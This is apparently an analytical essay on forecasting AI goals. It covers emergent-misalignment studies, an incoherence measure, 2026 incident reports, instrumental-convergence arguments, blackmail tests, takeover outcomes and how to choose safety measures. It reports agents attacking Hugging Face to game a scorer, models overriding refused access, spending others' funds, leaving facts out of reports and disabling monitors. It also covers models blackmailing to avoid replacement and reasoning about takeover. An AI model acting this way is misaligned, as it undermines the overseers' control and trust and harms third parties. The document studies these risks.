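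A score of 0.80 means that the method ranks such a pair of cases correctly four times out of five. Its accuracy can also be measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, for which lower is better. Failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. The method scored 0.13, roughly a fifth better. That may be accurate enough for deciding which datasets to inspect first, but not for declaring a dataset safe.

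The formula relied almost entirely on how strongly a dataset encouraged misbehaviour in general, so it is probably better at predicting that a model will get worse than at predicting how. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove bad training examples, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

The training method, as well as the data, can affect whether a model takes on a misaligned persona. In an experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on insecure code by two methods. Adjusting a small set of added parameters activated a misaligned persona, but adjusting all the model's parameters on the same data did not. Two developers with identical data could therefore need different forecasts if they use different training methods.

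*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival explanation of these models' misbehaviour. It proposes that harmful training can both make the assistant's character more malicious and damage the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, some of the misbehaviour reflects confusion rather than malicious aims.

### Systematic error and incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about AI failures in general. A model might fail because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, or because it is a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal.

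To tell these apart, they give a model the same question many times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The total error equals bias² + variance, and they define "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error.

Suppose an electricity company needs ten spare transformers and asks several AI systems how many to order. The first always answers 14. Its average squared error is 16, and its incoherence is 0 because the error is entirely systematic. The second answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average squared error is also 16, but its incoherence is 1 because its average answer is correct. The third answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average answer is 12, so its squared bias is 4. Each answer is 2 away from that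 average, so its variance is also 4, and its incoherence is 0.5 because variance makes up half of the total error.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They tested the models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might have been because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about as accurate.

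Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or increased with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

That forecast relies heavily on the incoherence measure. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as bias and variance both fall and the system becomes safer. If squared bias falls from 8 to 2 and variance falls from 8 to 6, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. A system can also be biased without having a goal, since a model that has learned a wrong fact will repeat it every time.

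Variable behaviour doesn't rule out a stable goal. A chess program that plays a different opening in every game looks incoherent until you score its results instead of its moves. An AI that wants approval might flatter one user and argue with another. The models also date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best ones of 2026.

Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduces incoherence. If the company averaged four independent answers from the third system in the example, the variance would fall from 4 to 1 and the squared bias would stay at 4, so incoherence would fall from 50% to 20%. A company that pools the work of many copies of a system could therefore remove much of the inconsistency, but the systematic error would remain.

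### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

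Many of these agents had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not intended. The agents tried to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up the check that worried the agents. The agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. Even someone who knew exactly what the agents wanted would not have predicted the attack without also knowing about this false belief.

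Wanting a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought research into cheating would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

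The agents kept up these efforts for several days, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long tasks make AI behaviour incoherent. Sharing information may have worked like averaging answers, so that one agent's odd idea mattered less than the group's common aim. However, the agents' coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

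METR had unusually good evidence about the motive, including more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. The agents openly discussed cheating in that reasoning. OpenAI tries not to train on such reasoning, so the models have less incentive to disguise it.

The evidence still has gaps. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", and the attackers had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. The investigators could not question the main model involved, which was an internal model. They could question GPT-5.6 Sol, but Redwood Research estimates that the model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

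If researchers could run the main model again, they could test METR's explanation by telling new copies that the scorer checks only the final answer. Agents that only wanted to pass should then submit the answer without attacking Hugging Face. If the agents attacked anyway, they must have had some other motive as well.

### Other incidents disclosed in 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests. Such a breach need not involve a misaligned motive, because a model that mistakes a real company for its practice target may be trying to do what its testers asked.

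In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, which it considers less serious. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, an article in Russian, says that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website to report that it might have information about a murder and remembered seeing a man who matched the description. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Falsely claiming to remember a suspect serves no obvious goal, unless completing forms had become a goal in itself. This looks more like one of the accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect than part of a plan.

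OpenAI disclosed four more incidents the same month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them. Financiarul's Romanian-language article *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes one in which a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused it access. Its written reasoning raised ethical concerns several times, but the model did not stop.

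In another case, a model needed funds on a test version of a cryptocurrency network and spent someone else's. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model considered whether this was acceptable and judged the funds worthless and effectively abandoned. The model's final report did not mention where the funds came from. OpenAI concluded that the model needed the owner's consent but had relied on its own estimate of the harm.

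In these two cases, the models seem to have wanted to finish the task and to have treated permission as something to weigh against that goal. A third agent is harder to explain. It knew it was not allowed to use the internet, but it kept working on a way to get access after it had found another way to answer the question, and even after the task was over. It resembles the game-playing agent that kept collecting keys it no longer needed.

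Yoshua Bengio has suggested that an automated grader can reward successful cheating because it fails to detect it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. He proposed this to explain the attack on Hugging Face, but it also fits the hospital case. Financiarul reports that the AI model checking the hospital task marked some of the answers as correct and did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. This supports Bengio's hypothesis but doesn't show that such rewards caused the incident.

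### Comparing these motives with the forecasts

The motives in the OpenAI incidents are mostly of kinds that Kokotajlo and his colleagues listed in April 2025. The attack on Hugging Face looks largely like reward-seeking. Kokotajlo had thought this motive far more likely to be prominent than Larsen did. The models that overrode a refusal or acted without permission fit the forecast that training would weaken rules when following them lowered a model's score. The agent that kept trying to reach the internet may have been pursuing a proxy goal.

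None of this proves that Kokotajlo was right and Larsen wrong. They were forecasting the goals of a more capable system, and a motive that explains one attack may not be prominent in a model's behaviour overall. The list also made it easy to be roughly right, because it included almost every kind of goal anyone had proposed. Reading it would not have led anyone to expect hundreds of agents to attack a company to learn about a scorer.

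The incidents are also a biased sample of AI motives. Companies can disclose only what they notice, and an AI with a long-term plan to gain power would try to hide it until it was likely to succeed. The disclosures do not clearly show such a plan, but they would probably look much the same if a few models had one. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

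Even the developer may not know the motive behind an AI's actions. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that, after two such cases in October, OpenAI could not tell whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR says outside experts need to be able to run the models and analyse their training data to find the causes.

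The laboratory studies show why access to the model matters. Betley and colleagues could train a model on insecure code again, this time with an innocent reason for the request, and Jose and Stastny could repeat their training with a different instruction. In both cases, the change in the model's behaviour helped show what had caused the misalignment. METR could not run such a test for the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to the main model either.

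## Whether different goals lead to the same danger

If nearly every goal would lead an AI to do the same dangerous things, a planner can prepare for them without knowing the AI's goal. If different goals lead to different conduct, she has to learn more about the goal or divide her efforts among several possibilities. Much of the dispute over details is therefore about instrumental convergence, the claim that different goals lead to the same conduct. If that claim is false, we can infer little from the chess analogy about an AI whose goal nobody knows.

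The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for instrumental convergence in 2008, and Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom lists means such as staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Each would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay for general readers, argues that a powerful AI would probably benefit from making sure nobody can turn it off, whatever its aim, and that controlling the whole world would help with almost any aim. The essay therefore predicts disaster by default from powerful AI systems whose aims are unintended and ambitious.

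### Three outcomes against one

Suppose an AI can either let its developers shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. An observer who knows nothing about the AI's goal might treat the values it places on the four outcomes as independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest value. Three of the four require staying on, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on gave the AI 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100.

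The draws don't have to be independent. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value falls on an outcome that requires staying on.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) uses this kind of counting to prove a much more general result. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. Suppose one part of this environment offers a copy of all the options in another part, and perhaps more. Whatever rewards the agent starts with, if they are rearranged among the states in every possible way, the larger part will be the better choice at least as often as the smaller part, provided certain conditions hold. The paper defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best result it could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If the values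 of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best available value averages 1/2 for a single outcome, 2/3 for a choice of two and 3/4 for a choice of three.

Such models usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions make it worth avoiding, at least for an agent that cares about its average reward over the very long run. One example is the video game Pac-Man, when going left means being eaten by a ghost. Most possible reward functions are very different from the game's real scoring, but most still favour going right, because a living player can reach thousands of situations while a dead player can reach only one.

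The agent does not have to choose perfectly. In the example with four outcomes, an agent that always picked its second-favourite would also stay on three times in four, because each outcome is equally likely to have the second-highest value. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorem to many kinds of decision-maker whose choices people can redirect by changing a setting, such as the reward.

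These results are about most reward functions, and applying them to a real AI takes further steps. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking in trained systems "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on, and the agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun was not optimising its training reward. Turner and colleagues say that superhuman systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that developers usually try to specify good rewards rather than picking them arbitrarily. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

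### Wanting something and going after it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow splits Bostrom's claim in two. The first part is that power or resources would be useful to an AI if it had them, and the second is that the AI would find it rational to pursue them. Gallow thinks that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail. Similarly, an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

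Some people have answered that a superintelligence would sacrifice little to acquire resources. Gallow replies that this assumes something about the AI's desires, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants. An AI that most wants to calculate the digits of pi might dislike every minute it spends on anything else, including taking over the world.

To test the second part of the claim, Gallow imagines an AI whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome. He proves that in a single decision with no later choices, the AI is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one is seizing a country and the other is switching itself off. This is not what we would expect if random desires alone made seizing resources the default.

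It is consistent with the three-in-four calculation because the two compare different things. The AI is exactly as likely to prefer shutting down as to prefer the plan "stay on and choose outcome B". But staying on is the first step of three of the four plans, and its advantage comes from letting the AI choose among their outcomes later. If a lottery picked the outcome instead, the AI's chance of preferring to stay on would fall to one in two, as long as the values came from a symmetrical distribution.

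Gallow accepts a version of this. He finds that random desires make an AI somewhat more likely to pick acts that leave it more choices later, leave less to chance, or preserve its desires. He finds no such bias towards surviving, gaining resources or becoming more intelligent. For instance, keeping a novel and disruptive AI running may leave more to chance than shutting it down, and an AI that makes itself smarter may be unsure what it will then decide. When a reader objected that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later, Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what random desires would favour in that case.

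His results are less comforting than his conclusion may suggest. He also proves that when an AI makes a one-off choice among three acts, and can care about every difference in their consequences, it has at least a 25% chance of picking any given act. If one of the three would destroy humanity, no developer should accept that risk, even though catastrophe is far from certain. The guaranteed minimum shrinks quickly as the number of acts grows, to about 0.2% for ten, though the real chance could be much higher.

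Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is in dispute. This matters for planning because an AI without that bias might not resist retraining. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's own example of an exception is an AI that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. If pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right one changes it back, then changing its goal is the best way to achieve its original goal.

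### How far power can be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that agents with different goals will tend to seek power. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first option widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can get much the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

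Real choices rarely take this form, since gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no general ranking of power can settle every case. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. One option lets it rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each.

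Suppose an agent faces ten equally likely outcomes and can either rule one out or raise the probability of one to 25%, leaving the others equally likely. An "easy to please" agent, which considers nine outcomes perfect and one worthless, should rule out the worthless one. That guarantees it a perfect result, while the other option would give it only about a 92% chance. A "hard to please" agent, which values only one outcome, should raise that outcome's probability to 25%, because ruling out another would give it only about an 11% chance. Which option offers more power therefore depends on what kind of goal the agent has.

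Tarsney thinks this problem matters much less if an AI has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would let it bring about almost anything. Most goals would give an AI a strong reason to seek such power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to try. Convergence would predict less in a world where many strong parties keep each other in check, because an AI there might have to give up a good deal for a small increase in influence.

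He also points out that having power, in his sense, does not always mean taking it from someone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other. An AI that wants something people would refuse it is competing with them in this way, so its particular goal matters even if every AI wants power.

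### Goals that training selects

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the forecast of catastrophe requires very strong convergence. Many kinds of AI would have to pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. It is not enough to show that power is useful, or even that AI systems would seek some of it. Most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, because their other values hold them back.

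In his view, the theorem about shutdown does not close this gap. The theorem would help explain why people could not turn off an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why the AI would be trying to take over. An AI that wants to save whales would also prefer to be in a better position to save them. Defenders can answer that resisting shutdown is itself a loss of control, even when the AI has no interest in ruling anyone. That is true, but the amount of damage would then depend on what the AI did next.

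Thorstad also questions the counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states where the AI counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the earlier example, dividing shutdown into nine outcomes that differ only in the number on a dark screen would lower the chance that staying on is best from 75% to 25%.

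A defender will object that a sensible AI would regard nine dark screens as one outcome. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection but thinks it abandons the defender's argument, because counting states no longer shows what the AI will do. A better version of the objection is that money, energy and time lead to outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals. This seems right for a large class of goals, but it assumes something about what AI systems value, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

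His most important objection is that training doesn't produce goals at random. For example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but there was never a real chance of his ending up with them swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would create many more possible sets of values that favour crime, without making him more likely to commit a crime.

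In the example with four outcomes, suppose that nine times in ten, training makes an AI value an accepted shutdown above everything else, and otherwise leaves its values random. The chance that it prefers to stay on is then a tenth of 75%, or 7.5%. But training could also raise the chance above 75%. Developers who reward a system for finishing long projects may teach it to value staying on, because it can't finish a project if someone switches it off halfway. The 75% figure is the estimate of someone who knows nothing about how the AI was made, and the chance for a real system could be lower or higher.

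Thorstad is optimistic about what training produces. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model would not misread the instruction in the way older thought experiments described. It is weaker evidence about what would guide the model's actions, since the OpenAI model that took the hospital data had also voiced ethical concerns.

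### The features of a goal that change the danger

These arguments suggest that an AI's exact goal may matter less than a few of the goal's general features. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible over the next thousand years and one that wants as many digits of pi would be dangerous in much the same way. An AI that wants ten paperclips by lunchtime is a different kind of threat, even though it also wants paperclips.

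One such feature is how much the goal demands. If the electricity company's scheduler has the goal of getting its list below ten faults, it can stop once it has deleted enough entries, but if the goal is to have as few faults as possible, it has a reason to continue. Even a limited target can give it a reason to do more. If its goal is to be as certain as possible that the list will stay below ten, it might go on to lock the technicians out of the log, because there will always be some chance that one of them adds an entry.

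It also matters how much the AI cares about later outcomes. Suppose an AI that stays on must wait one step before reaching its chosen outcome, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the values of the four outcomes and the waiting step are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that staying on is best is 0.5 + 0.25γ. This is close to 50% for an AI that cares almost only about the next step, with γ near 0. It is 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues make the same point about their model, in which an agent that looks only one step ahead has no tendency to favour the side with more options. Since seizing power might take months, an AI that cares only about the next hour would have little reason to begin.

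An AI's attitude to risk also matters. Suppose it safely controls one unit of computing power and could try to seize 100, but would lose everything if it failed. If it values every unit equally, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it controls, it gets 1 from not trying and 10 from success, so it should try only when its chance is above 10%. An AI that wants exactly one unit already has it, so it should never try.

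These answers change if the AI is about to lose what it has. Suppose the developers plan to leave it with only 0.04 units. For the square-root AI, staying put is then worth only 0.2, so it should try whenever its chance is above 2%. The AI that wanted just one unit now has a reason to try too. A cautious AI can therefore become dangerous when people threaten it. For the same reason, developers might make an AI safer by using a small amount of resources to give it some of what it wants.

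Finally, a goal may cover some lasting state of the world or only the current task. The AI that fetches milk has no use for power once it has delivered the milk, and fitness-seekers and schemers differ largely in how far their aims extend beyond training. An AI with a narrow goal is less likely to try to take permanent control, but it can still do serious harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, mostly wanted to pass one test.

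Developers may find these features easier to predict than the exact goal, since they know how long their training tasks last and how much initiative they reward. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* assumes a worrying trend, in which companies push their systems to be more autonomous and ambitious. It gives the example of two snack companies whose AI systems compete to make the more addictive snack. The length of a task is only a rough guide, though, because a proxy goal might reach further or less far than the task that produced it.

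### Blackmail in a test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested how 16 language models from several companies behave in fictional workplaces when someone threatens their goals or their continued operation. In the best-known scenario, a model was told to serve American interests and given access to a company's email. It read in the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive was about to replace the model with another AI, and that he was having an affair. The model could accept these changes or blackmail him over the affair.

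Many models chose blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers then varied the scenario to see which parts mattered. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans could lead to harmful behaviour on its own. Harmful behaviour also persisted, at somewhat different rates, when the researchers assigned the models different goals. These results support the view that the content of a goal can matter less than the situation an AI is in. They don't fully support the usual explanation, though. If the company's plans already suit an AI's goal, being replaced need not set that goal back, so a model that resists anyway may be protecting itself for some other reason, or imitating the threatened machines it has read about.

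Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The scenarios placed the threat and the secret close together in a few emails and left the models few other ways to protect their goals, so blackmail may have looked like the obvious next step in the story. Anthropic also said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of trials, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. That could mean the model behaves worse when it thinks the consequences are real, but those trials may also have differed in other ways.

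The rates are therefore very weak evidence of how often an office AI would blackmail anyone. They do show that the models of 2025 could work out a harmful way to avoid replacement and choose it without anyone suggesting it. The experiment also did not test most of the features discussed above, such as whether a goal lasts for hours or decades, and whether it is modest or unlimited.

### Whether a takeover would kill everyone

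Even if every ambitious AI would try to seize power, what happened to people afterwards could still depend on its motive. Soares and Christiano disagreed about this in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*.

Besides the AI's possible use of the energy and matter in living things, Soares gives two reasons in the post to expect that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. It could take the sun's energy, which would freeze the Earth even if the AI never touched anyone. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could be a serious rival, and killing those people would be easier than watching them forever. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after cars arrived. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around, and he thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care about humans in that way.

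Christiano thought an AI takeover reasonably likely to cause billions of deaths, but he put the chance at about 50%, not 99%. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping the Earth fit for people while it expanded into space might delay it by about a month. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive, or for killing them, would outweigh such a small gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on gods that most people don't believe in.

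He thought people were more likely to die for other reasons. Several AI systems might fight one another, and a side that gained a few days by ignoring human survival could win a much larger share of everything. A weaker AI might kill many people during the takeover because it had no other way to control them. Or an AI's particular preferences might lead it to kill people, for example if it wanted to turn the Earth into a data centre, disliked people, or was too impatient to wait a month. Impatience therefore makes an AI less likely to plan a takeover but more likely to kill people after a successful one.

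Soares replied that he had not thought about the question much and had meant the post to cover only the basics. He did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he suspected it would replace them with a version it preferred, which he counted as death. He also said he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity would be denied some small future, perhaps on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He thought such a future mattered little compared with the loss of everything else people could have made of the universe.

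Another commenter objected that most people care much more about whether their families survive than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that they will almost certainly die, when the speaker actually expects humanity to lose most of its future, may frighten them for the wrong reason. Soares disagreed that he had been misleading, because he saw few plausible futures after such a takeover that he would not call death.

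Christiano has the stronger argument about the resources an AI would save by killing people, provided that the AI has already taken over and has no rivals. The saving would be tiny, so it is a weak reason to expect killing from an AI that has any feelings about people at all. But his argument does not show that an AI would have such feelings or that they would be kind, and an AI could satisfy a preference for people in ways that people would hate. One commenter who shared many of Christiano's doubts first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over, and later lowered the estimate to about 20%. Nobody in the exchange thought that a misaligned AI's seizure of power would be acceptable even if people survived it.

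## Which safety measures depend on the details

A planner has to choose safety measures before anyone has settled whether most AIs would seek power. A detail such as an AI's motive matters to her plan only if learning it could change which measures she chooses.

Health researchers use this test to decide which studies are worth paying for. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a policy to cut traffic pollution, which a government will adopt only if it would prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The average estimate is 375, so the government would not adopt it, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 120 to 800. Learning the true figure would change the decision only if it were above 500. If it were 700, for example, the government would adopt the policy, which would prevent 200 more strokes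 a year than it needs to justify its cost.

The value of information is how much better a planner can expect to do by choosing after she gets the information than by choosing without it.

### What knowing the motive is worth

Suppose the electricity company's engineer knows that no manager told the scheduler to delete entries. She thinks there is a 60% chance that its goal is a short fault list and a 40% chance that its goal is to avoid replacement. If she does nothing, the harm will be 100 on some scale. She has time for only one measure. She can retrain the system so that short lists no longer earn reward, promise to keep it in use, or go back to a paper log. The paper log is slow and loses some reports, but it works the same way whatever the scheduler's goal is.

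| Measure | Harm if it wants a short list (60%) | Harm if it wants to avoid replacement (40%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the system | 10 | 90 | 42 |
| Promise to keep it | 90 | 20 | 62 |
| Use a paper log | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Without knowing the motive, she should choose paper, by a small margin. If she could find out the motive, she would retrain the system in one case and make the promise in the other, and the expected harm would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. Knowing the motive would therefore reduce the expected harm by 40 − 14 = 26.

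Now suppose the paper log works better and leaves harm of only 5. She would use it whatever the motive, so knowing the motive is worth nothing. But if the paper log costs 30 in clerks' wages, the harm and wages total 35. The log is still her best choice if she doesn't know the motive, but knowing it would bring the total down to 14, so the knowledge is worth 21.

In this example, the knowledge has no value if the paper log's harm and cost total 10 or less. Above 10, its value rises with the total, reaching 28 when the total is 42. Beyond that, the value stops rising because she would retrain the system anyway.

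People disagree about whether the details matter largely because they disagree about how well general measures would work and how serious their drawbacks would be. Someone who thinks a halt to AI development would remove nearly all the danger, with tolerable drawbacks, has little use for a theory of AI motives. Such a theory is more useful to people who expect a halt to have serious drawbacks or to leave much of the danger in place.

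They may also disagree about whether a halt will happen. Suppose the paper log would reduce the harm to 5 with no downside, but it needs approval from a board that refuses seven times in ten, and a refusal would come too late to try anything else. The expected harm of asking is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 100 = 71.5. Retraining is now the better bet, and knowing the motive is worth 28. Two people can therefore agree on how well a general measure would work but disagree about whether the details matter, because one of them expects the board to refuse.

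The example also assumes that she can take only one measure. If she could both retrain the system and make the promise, and neither interfered with the other, she would reduce the harm to 14 without knowing the motive. She would waste only the resources she spent on the measure she didn't need.

Any real test of motive will sometimes be wrong. If a test identifies either motive correctly 80% of the time, acting on its result reduces expected harm by 10.8, to 29.2. That is less than half the reduction that certainty would bring. The test brings no reduction if a scheduler that fears replacement can always pass for one that just wants a short list. An engineer who trusted such a test would always retrain the system, expecting harm of 10, but the true average would be 42, which is worse than if she had used paper.

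*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the idea to AI companies. It recommends the experiments that would most change the uncertainty about a risk, and suggests finding them by checking which uncertain number in a risk model raises the upper estimate most. This is useful, but learning more about a risk doesn't always change a decision. If the engineer learned that doing nothing would cause harm of 150, not 100, she would know much more about the risk but would still choose paper.

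Planners can also deal with ignorance by assuming the worst, but this can cause false alarms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says that evaluations based on very cautious assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no good reason. A company that has stopped work for several false alarms may ignore the next alarm.

### Five measures and what they depend on

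Real measures differ in which details they need.

| Measure | Does the AI's motive matter? | Does its method matter? | What else a planner needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development | Hardly | Hardly | Whether rivals would stop, which systems to forbid and when to begin |
| Limiting a system's access | A little | Yes | Which access the system needs for its work |
| Retraining | Yes | Partly | Whether training removes the motive or teaches the system to hide it |
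| Hardening biological and cyber defences | Hardly | Yes | Who is likely to attack, and with what resources |
| Emergency response | Hardly | Partly | Where the system is running and who can switch it off |

Halting AI development depends much more on people than on AI motives. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes the main obstacles. The world doesn't agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, companies and governments want the benefits of stronger systems, and each developer has reason to think its rivals will carry on if it stops. Anyone drafting a ban must also decide what to forbid. The ban could cover only systems more advanced than today's, though that line would be fuzzy, or all machine learning, or just the scarce chips that large models need. To choose, a planner needs some idea of which systems are dangerous, but she doesn't need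 to know what they would want.

The best time for a pause depends on how safety research progresses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that uses a 12-month lead over its rivals to pause and moves its research computing to safety. Safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. An early pause protects more of the later development, but what researchers learn from weak models may be less useful for strong ones. The paper finds that waiting is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained early would have become less useful. In its main example, a threefold rise in productivity wasn't enough to change the best starting date. Choosing when to pause doesn't require a theory of AI motives, but it does require more detail than a call to stop provides.

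Limiting an AI system's access blocks only the methods that the limits cover. A system with no internet connection can't send money or rent computers, whatever its goal, but it can still mislead the person who reads its answers. A planner who doesn't know the system's goal has to restrict everything that might be dangerous, which makes the system less useful. If she knew that the electricity company's scheduler aimed only to keep its list of faults short, she could block its access to the fault log and leave it in charge of the repair vans.

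Of the five measures, retraining depends most on the model's motive. Giving models permission to cheat kept those that learned to cheat from becoming misaligned more generally, but the researchers had a good idea of the cause. Without that, retraining can make the problem worse. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes how this happens in Ajeya Cotra's story about an AI called Alex. Alex sometimes hides flaws in its work to get a higher score, and the developers catch and penalise some of these cases. The penalties select for a version of Alex that is more careful not to get caught. After several rounds, the developers see no misbehaviour, but Alex still has the same goals.

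Biological defences such as vaccines and cyber defences such as offline backups are useful only against particular methods of attack. They protect against attacks by people as well as by AI systems, which is part of their appeal to those who favour resilience.

When an emergency response begins, responders can usually tell something about the method of harm from the damage, an advantage that planners may overlook. A hospital, for example, can treat poisoned patients without knowing why someone poisoned the water. But responders need time to act, and in the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky describes, nobody would be left to respond.

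### Giving an AI what it wants

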